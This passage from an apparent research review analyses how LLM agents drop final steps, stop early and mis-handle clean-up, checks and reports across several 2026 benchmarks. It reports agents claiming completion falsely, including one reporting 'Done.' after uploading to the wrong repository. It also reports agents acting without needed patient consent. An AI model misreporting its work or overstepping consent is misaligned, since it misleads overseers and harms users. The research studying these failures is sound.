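| It applied a rule for the whole reply to only one section | 19 |
| It left out required content or broke a length limit | 18 |

Mittal calls the third group "terminal omission", but by this description the models did write the closing phrase, at the end of the original task, before moving on to the added one. In a postcompletion error, the phrase would be missing altogether. The first four groups contain 169 of the 187 cases, and most of these could come from a model treating the prompt as two separate jobs and the formatting instruction as part of the first.

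Ambiguity can't explain every failure. One prompt called for a rewritten sentence and prohibited commas "in your response", which clearly covers everything the model writes. DeepSeek avoided commas in the sentence but used two in the arithmetic after it. In another case, Llama only had to answer a trivia question in capitals, but it wrote "Binnacle" in title case. These are real lapses, but the rules applied to the whole reply rather than to a final step.

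Mittal also tested a version of the prompt with a reminder, and compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. With five arithmetic problems, it was 92.6% for o4-mini, 100% for DeepSeek and 98.1% for Llama. Mittal interprets this as recovery from forgetting. But the new version also put the formatting instruction first, under a heading in capitals, and removed the essay or song, so the end of the one remaining task was also the end of the reply. Removing the ambiguity between the two could have produced much of the improvement, and Mittal acknowledges not testing the changes separately.

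Mittal isolated the reminder in a further experiment, which combined one, two, three or five formatting instructions with zero, one or three arithmetic problems, with and without a closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that followed every instruction by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 1.7 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Llama. Its effect varied widely between combinations, but each had only ten prompts. With five instructions, for example, the reminder raised DeepSeek's rate from 50% to 80% when there were three arithmetic problems and lowered it from 70% to 40% when there was one. The average gains are far smaller than the 13 to 18 points in the main experiment, which suggests that the reminder sentence wasn't responsible for most of that improvement.

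The number of instructions mattered more. With three arithmetic problems, o4-mini followed a single instruction in 97.1% of replies but all five in only 32.5%. Llama's rate fell from 100% to 75%. Some decline is inevitable when a reply has to pass every check. A model that followed each instruction independently 90% of the time would follow all five only 59% of the time.

This experiment excluded the closing phrase but included an instruction to end with a postscript. DeepSeek followed it every time, Llama 98.6% of the time, and o4-mini 77.8% of the time. This is evidence against DeepSeek and Llama having a general weakness in following instructions about how to end a reply, unless the checking program accepted a postscript anywhere in the reply.

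Mittal also reports that adding a formatting instruction lowered accuracy on the task itself, which resembles the slowing in Smith's experiment. On a single arithmetic problem, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, and by 3 to 11 points for the other two models. The largest drop, from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, compares one problem without the instruction to three problems with it, so it doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the difficulty of doing three problems. Accuracy was higher with five problems, at 53.7%, which is hard to explain if load caused the drop.

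Mittal suggests that the added task competes with the instruction inside the model, but did not measure this. All the tests used single replies without tools, from models released in 2024 and 2025. They show that a second task makes models less likely to follow a formatting instruction throughout a reply, but not that models forget to do something at the end.

### Reminding without a request

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model raises an earlier fact when it becomes important. In one scenario, a user mentions that their cello is in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says they have arrived. The model should remind them to take the cello. The test has 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios, including deadlines, personal rules, interrupted work and temporary shortcuts in code.

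Each scenario comes in two or three versions. In the basic version, the trigger appears alone ("I've arrived"). In the *overloaded* version, the user also asks for something unrelated in the same message, such as a restaurant. Some scenarios also have a *negative* version in which no reminder is due, for example because the driver has already mentioned the cello. A model that always gave reminders would get full marks on the first two versions and none on the negative one.

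| Model | Reminded, basic | Reminded, overloaded | Silent when no reminder was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 missed very few reminders but gave one in more than half of the cases that didn't need it. GPT-4o missed more reminders but gave fewer unnecessary ones. Zhang and colleagues then changed the instructions on a sample of 260 tasks. Telling GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" raised its score on the basic tasks from 60% to 88%, but lowered its score for staying silent when no reminder was needed from 88.3% to 53.3%. Warning GPT-5.2 against false alarms raised its score for staying silent from 41.7% to 55%, but lowered its score on overloaded tasks from 92% to 57%.

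This trade-off matters for housekeeping too, because an agent that deletes every file it has created, including ones the user wanted to keep, would score well on a count of missed clean-ups. People also make this kind of error, as when participants using the doughnut machine cleaned it after orders that didn't require cleaning.

The user in *TriggerBench* does not ask for a reminder, so failing to give one is not a postcompletion error. Zhang and colleagues also tested adding a general request, such as for a heads-up if the user seems to have forgotten something. In the scenarios about objects and changing circumstances, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 57.4% to 100% on the basic version, where the model had nothing else to do. On the overloaded version, where the model also had another request to answer, its score rose from 25% to only 60.2%.

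The interrupted-work scenarios come closest to using the end of a task as the cue. The user breaks off one job to deal with a maths or coding problem, and the model should bring them back to it afterwards. GPT-4.1 did so 96.4% of the time in the basic version and 23.2% of the time in the overloaded version. The end of the interruption was therefore a good cue only when it didn't come with a new request. The comparison with housekeeping steps is only partial, because in those the agent would have to finish off the old job rather than resume it.

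Zhang and colleagues also tested recalling a fact separately from acting on it. When they asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier detail, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). But it gave the reminder unasked over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40% of the time in the longest. In the scenarios about personal rules, the rate stayed near 90%, probably because the trigger repeated words from the rule. This resembles the advantage of focal cues in people, although similar results don't show that the mechanism is the same.

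One result bears on Smith's idea that holding an intention interferes with other tasks. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved 88.8% of a set of competition maths problems when one of these details came earlier in the conversation, and 90.7% when it didn't, a difference within normal variation. Solving the problems did seem to affect the reminders, which the model gave about 76% of the time after short chains of reasoning but about 40% after the longest. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of spare reasoning capacity, but longer reasoning also puts more text between the detail and the trigger. Among chains of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, reminders were more common after correct solutions (47.1%) than after wrong ones (37.8%), so length may not fully explain the drop.

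### Agents with delayed intentions

*TriggerBench* didn't include agents that use tools. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, came closer by putting eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent had to choose an everyday activity and decide whether any of its delayed tasks was due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Some cues appeared in the description of the scene. For others, the agent had to check a clock, an e-mail account or another source. The score penalised both kinds of error:

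score = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Without support, the models averaged 60.0%. They did best when they could switch on periodic nudges to check for new information, averaging 65.1%, with GPT-5.4 reaching 79.1%. Automatic nudges every 30 minutes helped agents catch more of the tasks that required checking, but also led to 489 actions that weren't due, compared with 178 when the agent controlled the nudges, and the average score fell to 57.8%.

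Even with the automatic nudges, agents completed only 15.8% of the tasks whose cues were hidden in sources other than the clock. In Smith's terms, these tasks depend on monitoring, which for an agent means making extra tool calls. An agent usually doesn't have to search for the cue for a housekeeping step. In the database upgrade, the successful test result appears in the agent's context window automatically, so the low score on hidden cues is weak evidence of how often agents drop that kind of step.

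Later work suggests that an agent can reduce both misses and false alarms, rather than trading one for the other. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a separate record of its pending intentions, each with its goal and any condition for acting. As new information arrives, the model checks the relevant intentions and decides whether to act, wait or find out more. On *PM-Bench*, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's hit rate from 48% to 64% and cut its false alarms from 57.5% to 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on both measures. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) takes a similar approach, but uses ordinary code to manage the list of intentions. It reports that small models using this method outperformed the best published setup for large ones.

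These systems remove a one-off intention from the list once the agent has issued the action or has evidence that someone has already dealt with it. Bei and colleagues point out that issuing an action doesn't prove that it achieved its purpose. For example, an agent could send the command to delete the customer data and cross off the task even though the file was still there.

*PM-Bench* also leaves out the decision that matters most for a housekeeping step, which is when to stop. Its simulated week moves on to the next step whatever the agent does, so an agent can miss a task but can't end the week early. In contrast, an agent upgrading a database can stop as soon as the test succeeds, even if housekeeping steps remain.

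## How a dropped final step differs from stopping too early

An agent can stop with work unfinished for many reasons, few of which involve a postcompletion step. Published studies often group all of these runs under one label, such as "premature termination". That group may include postcompletion errors, but it also includes runs in which the agent never reached the main goal or never worked out what else it had to do. Separating out the postcompletion errors requires checking each run against the four conditions, which concern the requirement, the agent's knowledge, the main goal and the chance to act.

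### Five similar failures

In each of these versions of the database upgrade, the agent sends a closing message while something is still undone.

| Failure | What happens in the database upgrade | Why it differs from a postcompletion error |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The test query fails and the agent ends the run anyway | The agent hasn't reached the main goal |
| Missing commit action | The agent makes the changes but never issues the command that makes them permanent | The agent hasn't reached the main goal, though it may look as if it has |
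| Step never planned | The agent plans only the upgrade and the test, and stops when both succeed | The agent may not have known that it had to delete the copy |
| Step knowingly declined | The agent keeps the copy on purpose, in case the operator wants to undo the upgrade | The agent chose to leave the step out |
| False completion report | The agent writes that it has deleted the copy, which is still on the disk | The label describes the message, and can apply alongside any of the others |

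A declined step can meet all four conditions. The operator required the deletion, the agent had read the instruction, the database was working, and nothing prevented the agent from deleting the file. But a postcompletion error is a slip, so a deliberate choice to keep the file doesn't count as one. The four conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. The trace often shows whether the agent forgot the step or declined it. An agent that writes "I have left the temporary copy in place" has clearly not forgotten it. A trace that doesn't mention the file is harder to interpret, because the agent could have decided to keep it without writing that down.

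A step that the agent never planned is the hardest of these to tell from a postcompletion error. The prompt included the instruction to delete the copy, so in one sense the agent knew about it. But if the agent wrote a plan and left the deletion out, the failure probably began during planning, before the agent had a deletion step to forget. Many agents write no plan, and then a single trace isn't enough to tell which error occurred.

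The truth of an agent's completion report is a poor guide to whether it dropped a housekeeping step. An agent can fail to delete a copy it made and still truthfully report that the main task is done. An agent that reports success after a failed test hasn't finished the main task, so no housekeeping step is due yet.

### The unsaved PDF

In *Are We There Yet?*, a desktop agent chose PDF as the export format but never clicked Save. This case is harder to classify. If an error is postcompletion only when the user already has what they came for, this one doesn't qualify, because there is no PDF. But there is a reasonable argument for treating it as a postcompletion error.

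A strict definition could separate two failures that have the same cause. Some psychologists explain postcompletion errors by the loss of an active goal once a person has achieved what they wanted. Choosing the PDF format was the last decision that depended on what the user wanted, and clicking Save would only have confirmed it. Ament found that people make more errors on steps that exist only because the device requires them, and clicking Save is arguably such a step. If agents stop when the work looks finished, the same process could produce both the unsaved PDF and the undeleted copy.

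This argument is flawed because it defines the goal as whatever the agent treated as reached. Nearly every agent that stops voluntarily treats its task as finished in some sense, including one that stops after a failed test. Premature termination would then count as a kind of postcompletion error rather than a distinct one.

There is also little evidence that the agent treated the goal as reached. Selecting a format doesn't normally produce a message that the file exists. *Are We There Yet?* attributes the failure to the agent not recognising when the selected option takes effect. On that reading, the agent didn't know how this part of the software worked, so the omission would be a mistake.

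A database example supports the opposing view better. Some databases let a program make provisional changes and discard them unless the program issues a commit command. Suppose the agent upgrades the database in this way and runs its test query before committing. The query returns the right answer because it reads the provisional changes, so the agent stops, and the database reverts to its old state. The agent had a real completion signal, and up to that point it behaved the same way as an agent that forgets to delete the copy, but its operator is left without the upgrade.

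It makes sense to define the main goal by what the user ends up with, and to record separately whether a completion signal appeared before the agent stopped. Researchers studying the causes could then compare the uncommitted upgrade with the undeleted copy without counting them as the same error.

The published figures don't show how often agents drop a final step compared with how often they stop too early. *Are We There Yet?* gives no count of missing commit actions. It reports termination failures in 76 of the 431 commands that GPT-5 partly completed (17.6%) and in 410 of 2,148 across all five models (19.1%), but this category combines agents that stopped too early with agents that kept going without making progress or repeated the same action.

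Another command in the study asked the agent to create a new Excel sheet and switch back to the previous tab. Like many housekeeping steps, switching back restores an earlier state. The agent created the sheet but failed to identify which sheet had been active before. The final spreadsheet looks the same as if the agent had forgotten to switch back, but the trace suggests that it had lost track of the information it needed for that step.

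### Patient cases closed too early

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides much larger numbers on agents that stop before the work is done. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the records of real patient advocates, who help people obtain care that a clinician has recommended. An agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription, order the walker and confirm that it arrived. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and must ask to learn the rest. It can take up to 150 actions, and closes the case by calling a tool named "finish".

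Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs in total. In 1,053 runs, the agent did not reach all the required outcomes. It called "finish" with required work still open in 744 of these incomplete runs (71%), while 219 runs reached the action limit. At least 90 incomplete runs ended in some other way, which Vasudevan and colleagues don't explain. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation (an action that changes something in the simulated world, such as submitting an order).

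The 744 runs are not necessarily cases of agents forgetting their last steps, because an open outcome could be anything the case required, including the walker itself. Vasudevan and colleagues also sorted the 834 incomplete runs that stayed under the action limit by what was missing. In 330 of them, the agent only had to obtain information, such as a fact, a document or confirmation of a delivery. In 146, only operations or forms were outstanding, and in 358 both kinds were. None of these groups corresponds to housekeeping, because the benchmark doesn't mark which outcomes are the main goal and which come after it.

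The strongest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment with two of the models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. The agent started with a verified route, which listed a sequence of operations that would complete the case, the evidence each one depended on, and any waiting periods. Everything else stayed the same, and the agent could still call "finish" at any time.

| Model | Measure | Without the route | With the route |
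|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | All required outcomes reached | 38.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Strict pass | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | All required outcomes reached | 52.5% | 97.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Strict pass | 44.0% | 97.2% |

A strict pass also requires that the agent had permission and evidence for what it did and avoided prohibited actions, so the rate of reaching all required outcomes is the more direct measure of stopping early.

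If the agents had known the remaining steps and lost track of them near the end, telling them the steps at the start should have made less difference. Many would presumably still have stopped once the main result came in. But with the steps given at the start, only 4 of 141 runs with Gemini and 3 of 141 with Muse Spark left a required outcome open. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that these models' main problem is finding the route. Of the four conditions, most of the early finishes fail the one about knowledge, and many probably also fail the one about the main goal.

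The design also makes the agent unlikely to forget what it has done. After each action, the software rebuilds a case file in the prompt that lists the facts found so far, the results of earlier actions and the number of actions remaining. The case file doesn't list the required outcomes, so the agent has to work those out from the brief and what it learns.

The main objection is that a route tells the agent what to do but also stays in the prompt as a checklist the agent can use to track its progress. Checklists can help people who already know a procedure, so the improvement doesn't rule out lapses. Separating the two effects would take a further experiment.

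Cases with longer verified routes had lower strict-pass rates (a rank correlation of −0.69). This favours the planning explanation, since longer routes should be harder to work out. It is not conclusive, because longer routes also have more steps to forget.

The other result is that each model tended to succeed or fail consistently on the same case. Gemini reached all the required outcomes in all three runs of 12 cases and in none of the three runs of 23, so only 12 cases had mixed results. If every run had had the same 38.3% chance of success, about 33 cases would have been mixed. People who forget a bank card usually remember it the next time, so lapses should produce more mixed results than this. But the consistency may only show that some cases are much harder than others, and a case with an especially forgettable step would also fail repeatedly.

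Human reviewers read the final summary of each run without knowing which model wrote it or how the run had been graded. They found 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, of which 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. These false reports don't show what the agent left out or whether it ever knew about it. Another 34% of summaries mentioned both finished and open work. An agent that lists an outstanding task in its closing message stopped for some reason other than forgetting it. The sorting is uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

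### An error the benchmark would miss

One of the cases does contain a clear postcompletion step. A woman's walker has broken, and the agent has to arrange a replacement and keep her safe in the meantime, which may involve requesting a walker on loan. The agent's brief includes the instruction to "close out any duplicate interim request once the replacement arrives". Cancelling any loan at that point is housekeeping, because the woman already has her new walker.

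The benchmark marks this cancellation as optional, so an agent that arranged a loan, delivered the walker and forgot to cancel would not be penalized. The verified route doesn't request a loan, so it has nothing to cancel. None of the 42 runs of this case reached all the required outcomes. The benchmark's large count of early finishes excludes the step in this case that best fits the definition.

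The completed runs contain a different kind of omission. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule, and in 164 of those the agent acted without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. As with a postcompletion step, the agent can get the result without obtaining consent. But the first permission failure typically came 42% of the way through the run, so agents can evidently omit such steps long before they reach the result. The equivalent in the database upgrade is skipping the safety copy in step 1.

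### How published taxonomies divide these failures

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) come close to this distinction in *Agent-Diff*. They tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and had another language model label the errors in 4,032 traces. The labelling instructions separate two kinds of unfinished work. In an *incomplete execution error*, the agent "planned subtasks but failed to attempt some entirely". In a *premature termination error*, it stops before finishing all the required steps because it concludes that the task is complete.

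The distinction is useful because a written plan is evidence that the agent knew about the step. But the definitions overlap, since an agent that plans to delete the customer data, doesn't do it and declares the job finished fits both. Neither definition depends on whether the agent had reached the main goal.

In their published results, Pysklo and colleagues merge the two labels into one category, incomplete execution. It appears in 29.5% of the runs they analysed, ranging from 8.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 64.3% for Llama 4 Scout. These percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent dropped a step it had planned.

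As an example of incomplete execution, they describe an agent that had to set up three calendar notifications but spent its remaining steps searching more than 60 calendars one at a time. It ran out of steps before setting up any of the notifications.

A better candidate appears in their table as an example of a reasoning failure. An agent using the model gpt-oss-120b planned to delete a calendar called "Old Courier Shifts", create new ones and update their permissions. It did everything except the deletion and then reported that all tasks were complete. The plan is good evidence that the agent knew about the deletion, and it could still have done it when it chose to stop. Deleting the old calendar was clean-up if the user mainly wanted the new ones, but the user may have wanted the deletion just as much. The summary of the agent's plan also mentions the deletion first, so the agent may have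 skipped an early step and never gone back to it.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, try to make such labels more exact by giving each of ten failure types a formal condition. Their condition for an *action mismatch*, in which an agent's action doesn't fit its reasoning, is roughly as follows:

mismatch = there is a step *t* where aligned(purpose at step *t* − 1, action at step *t*) is false

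Suppose the database agent writes that it will now delete the copy, but its next output is the closing message. This counts as a mismatch because the action doesn't fit the stated purpose. If the agent mentioned the deletion only in its opening plan, and its latest reasoning was about the test query, the same omission could pass the check, because the formula compares an action only with the step just before it. The formula is also less exact than it looks, because a language model decides whether "aligned" is true, using a written prompt.

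Their description of premature termination is much broader, covering any run that stops before the task is fully complete, "resulting in incomplete solutions or missing steps". An undeleted copy and a failed upgrade could both count. The undeleted copy could also fit two separate types in the same taxonomy, failing to follow instructions or overlooking relevant information from earlier in the run.

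Bi and colleagues built a test set of 303 traces by inserting failures into successful runs, so its mix of failures doesn't reflect how often each occurs in practice. They also kept only failures that made the whole task fail, which tends to exclude postcompletion errors because these by definition leave the main result intact. Even on these traces, their method identified the correct failure type only 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 18% to 21% for a language model that read the whole trace at once.

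In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) label the stage at which a failure appears separately from its cause. If an agent left out the last step, we know the stage, but we need separate evidence to say that it forgot the step. Their automated judge, which followed a detailed rubric and could inspect the agent's code, logs and data files, agreed with human experts better than one that read only the transcript (a kappa of 0.75 against 0.53). The two judges differed in more than their access to files, but the result suggests caution about labels based on a single reading of a transcript.

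### Why the counts can't be exchanged

The count of premature terminations can rise while the count of postcompletion errors falls, or the reverse. In the earlier example of 100 database runs, 60 agents reach a confirmed upgrade and 12 of those leave the copy behind. If 30 of the other 40 stop voluntarily with the upgrade unfinished, a broad label for stopping early covers 42 runs, of which at most 12 are postcompletion errors.

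Now suppose that a stronger model reaches a confirmed upgrade in 95 runs, leaves the copy behind in 19 of them, and stops early in the other five. The broad count falls from 42 to 24 because fewer runs stop early. The model is no better at cleaning up after an upgrade, since its error rate per opportunity is still 20%, and the number of undeleted copies has risen from 12 to 19.

### Classifying a trace

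The following questions apply to one required step left undone at the end of a run. Answering them requires the trace, the final state of the files or database, and the agent's instructions.

1. Did the procedure require the step, and was the instruction still in the context window when the step came due? If not, the agent had no such instruction or had lost it.
2. Did the agent attempt the step? If it did, the failure is one of execution, such as a deletion command that returned an error.
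3. Does the user have what they mainly wanted? If not, and the agent ended the run itself, this is premature termination. If the only thing missing is the action that puts the work into effect, record a missing commit action.
4. Could the agent still have acted? A turn limit or a lack of permission rules out a postcompletion error.
5. Does the trace show that the agent chose to leave the step out? If so, the agent declined it.
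6. Is there evidence that the agent knew the step was its job, such as a plan that includes it or other runs in which the agent does it? If so, classify the omission as a postcompletion error. If the only evidence is the instruction in the prompt, record it as a possible one, because the agent may never have planned the step.

Whatever the answers, the coder should compare the agent's closing message with the final state and record any false completion report as a second label. If the main goal is unclear at question 3, as with the old courier calendar, they should mark the case as ambiguous and report the error rate with and without that case.

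## What agent records show about clean-up, checking and reporting

Several recent studies recorded how agents handled clean-up, checks and reports near the end of a task. None was designed to find postcompletion errors, so each leaves at least one of the four conditions unconfirmed. The results also vary with the kind of step. Coding agents almost always remove their own debugging code, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to drop last steps. They are much less reliable at running unrequested checks and at accurately reporting what they did.

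### Debugging code

While fixing a bug, a coding agent often writes temporary code, such as a script that reproduces the bug or a line that prints a value. Leaving this code in the finished work would be much like leaving the customer data on the disk. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for such leftovers in 7,660 successful runs of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, using 18 models. Of these runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks based on real issues in GitHub projects. The rest came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

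They started from each *patch*, the set of changes that the agent submitted, and worked backwards:

1. They split the patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines.
2. They replayed the trace to find the last step that had written each block.
3. They labelled that step as debugging, fixing or cleaning up, mostly by asking a language model.
4. They removed each block in turn and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block was unneeded.

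On SWE-bench Verified, 3,987 blocks of code were unneeded, but only 154 of them (3.9%) came from debugging steps. Those 154 blocks were in 55 patches, less than 1% of all patches. Agents wrote most of the other unneeded blocks (83%) as part of the fix. On DeepSWE, the share from debugging was 3.7%.

Goel and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, that debugging leftovers would make up at least 40% of what was unneeded. When they counted every kind of edit, the share was 25.7%, but nearly all of that was tests that agents had written before the fix and probably meant to keep. The low figure for code therefore depends on setting tests aside, which they decided to do after a pilot study. It may also miss some leftovers. Any file with a name like "test_something.py" counted as a test, so the 154 would exclude a forgotten script with such a name. A block that an agent wrote while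 debugging and later revised during the fix counted as part of the fix.

Even so, this is the best evidence against the idea that agents generally forget to clean up. How far it applies to postcompletion steps depends on how often the agents had something to remove and when they removed it.

The patches show what agents left behind, but not how much temporary code they wrote. The 3.9% is a share of unneeded code, not an error rate per opportunity. If all 6,728 runs had produced something to clean up, 55 bad patches would mean an error rate of 0.8%. If only one run in ten had, the rate would be about 8%, close to the rate at which uninterrupted people forgot to clean the doughnut machine. Goel and colleagues don't report how many runs produced something to clean up.

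Removing a debugging line is a postcompletion step only if the bug is already fixed. In 4,860 of the SWE-bench Verified runs, all of the agent's own tests passed at some point, which is a clear completion signal. Goel and colleagues compared the patch at that point with the final one in 3,031 runs where the agent went on editing. The number of code blocks rose slightly, from 7,269 to 7,419, when it should have fallen if agents usually kept their debugging code until the tests passed and then removed it. New code could have hidden some removals, but much of the debugging code had probably been removed before the tests passed, or had never been in the project's files.

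What agents did after that signal is more informative. In 3,035 of the 4,860 runs (62%), they kept editing. The bug was usually fixed by then, since 97% of the earlier patches already passed the task's tests. In 2,939 of these runs, both the earlier and the final patch solved the task, and the later edits fell into three groups:

| Edits after the agent's own tests first passed | Runs |
|---|---|
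| Only tests, documentation or configuration | 1,472 |
| Edits that cancelled each other out | 1,259 |
| Changes to the program's code | 208 |

Half of these agents had a working fix and then made their remaining edits to material around it. An agent that wrote a temporary script and then deleted it would produce edits that cancel out, although Goel and colleagues don't say how many of the cancelling edits were of that kind. Passing tests clearly don't make agents stop immediately. The other 38% of runs are harder to interpret, because an agent that made no more edits may have had nothing left to do.

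The study covers only successful runs, which is mostly an advantage here because a postcompletion step is needed only after success. A more serious limit is that it covers only the patch. An agent could have left a server running, a rented cloud machine switched on or an entry missing from an outside log, and the patch would look the same. The patch probably wouldn't show the temporary copy in the database upgrade either, since that is a file on a disk rather than a change to a program.

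### Removing code that someone else left

*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to point the other way. Seven models attempted 200 clean-up tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 23%. To build each task, the researchers took code that a Python project's developers had deleted and put it back into a newer version, where it made some tests fail. The agent had to find and remove the old code, on average 257 lines across about 16 files, without breaking anything else.

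This is a much harder job than deleting a script that one has just written, because the agent has to work out which code is obsolete. Clean-up is also the main goal of these tasks, so failing at it isn't a postcompletion error. But Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate agents that can't clean up from agents that don't. They measured

deletion coverage = obsolete lines that the agent deleted ÷ obsolete lines that it should have deleted

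Three models did the same 40 tasks under two instructions. One instruction asked them to clean up the old code, and the other asked them only to repair what was broken. The table's repair score is the average share of failing test files that the agent fixed. A task scored zero if the agent broke any file that had worked before.

| Model | Coverage, asked to clean up | Coverage, asked to repair | Repair score, asked to clean up | Repair score, asked to repair |
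|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

Even when asked to clean up, the models left between 30% and 50% of the old code. Some of that is inability. When Yuan and colleagues also named the files that contained old code, GPT-6.1 Sol's coverage rose to 84.6%, so part of its difficulty was knowing where to look. (The same hint raised DeepSeek's coverage by 7 points and slightly lowered Qwen's.)

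When the models were asked only to repair, coverage fell by another 28 to 37 points. They could find and delete this code, as they did under the other instruction, but they left it in place. Their repair scores hardly changed, so they could mostly fix the tests without deleting it.

Nobody had asked these agents to clean up, so this behavior doesn't meet the condition that the omitted step was required, even though it looks like stopping once the main goal is met. Leaving the code alone may even have been the right decision, since someone who asks for a repair might not want a patch that also deletes 250 lines from 16 files. The experiment would be better evidence about postcompletion errors if it had included a third instruction, to repair the fault and then remove the old code.

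### Checking that a change worked

After making a change, an agent can check that the result is what the user wanted. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this step. Six models completed a task with a simple service, such as scheduling an event in a calendar. The service then changed without warning, for instance by renaming the participants field from "attendees" to "guests". When the agent got a second, similar task, it often copied its earlier request. The service accepted the request but ignored the field it no longer recognised, so the new calendar event had no participants.

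The agent could discover this by retrieving the stored event, which Xu and colleagues call reading back. In one set of 350 runs, agents used the outdated format 281 times:

| After using the outdated format | Runs | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not read back the change | 184 | 1 |
| Agent read back the change | 97 | 94 |

These agents skipped the check about two times in three, and skipping it made them fail the task almost every time. But Xu and colleagues hadn't required the check, and had told the agents only to carry out each request with the tools and then reply with a brief message. The main goal was also unmet, because the event lacked the participants the user had asked for. The service's reply that it had accepted the request was a false completion signal, and most of these runs are cases of premature termination.

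In another condition, Xu and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions for the whole conversation) to read back the stored result before reporting completion and correct anything that didn't match. The share of runs with a read-back rose from 30% to 92%, and the success rate rose from 46% to 91%. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling never read back the result, and their success rates were 35%, 5% and 38%. With it, their success rates rose to 83%, 81% and 98%.

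Most of the missing checks were therefore missing because nobody had asked for them. The remaining 8%, out of roughly 360 runs, is the closest figure in these studies to a per-opportunity error rate for a required final step. It isn't a rate of postcompletion errors, because agents had used the outdated format in 84% of these runs and so hadn't yet reached the main goal when the check was due.

An example could also prompt agents to check their changes. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's first task with an example they had written. When the example ended with a read-back, agents read back their own change in 84% of runs, compared with 17% when it left that step out.

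Agents sometimes see a mistake in the result and don't correct it. In another condition, the service returned the stored event after every change, so the agent didn't need to ask for it. Success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent had received a record that showed the mistake but made no further change. A count of completed checks would include these runs as successes.

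### Reports and handover notes

Agents rarely leave out the closing report, since in the usual agent loop the closing message ends the run. Reports are more often wrong than missing. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience reported that the task was done at the end of 347 of their 348 failed runs.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

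To see what kinds of claim were wrong, they analysed a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the *pull request* (the proposal to add them to the project) was unaffected. This is closer to a missing commit action than to a forgotten housekeeping step, because the user didn't have what they had asked for.

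Only 13 of the claims misstated what the agent had done or when it had done it. In one report, the agent listed a tooltip among seven places it had updated, when it had added only the supporting code. The low count is weak evidence that agents rarely skip housekeeping steps and then claim to have done them, because the collection contains only errors that a user noticed. A user is unlikely to challenge a claim about a temporary file that has no effect on the result.

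The 435 reports also don't show how often agents fail to report at all. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 conversations and took one report from each where they could. The 33 conversations that yielded no report dropped out of the sample, so a missing report could not count as an error.

Written records other than the closing message are easier to forget, but these studies contain little about them. Yang and colleagues describe one agent that remembered to update a project's status file but wrote that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct number was 10.

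Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents software repairs with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as a source folder they had no permission to change. The agents could fill in a ticket to hand the work over to a person. A language model rated 3,149 of these tickets on how well they described four things. At least 99.6% fully described the obstacle, the help the agent needed and the point at which work could resume. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, meaning what it had changed, what it had tested and what remained to be done.

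The agents may have forgotten to record their progress, but the design of the ticket is a simpler explanation. It had fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted remedies, the requested help and the condition for resuming, which agents filled in, but none for progress. In some runs, the agent may also have had little progress to describe because it couldn't edit the code at all. These agents also hadn't reached their main goal, since the obstacle had prevented the repair.

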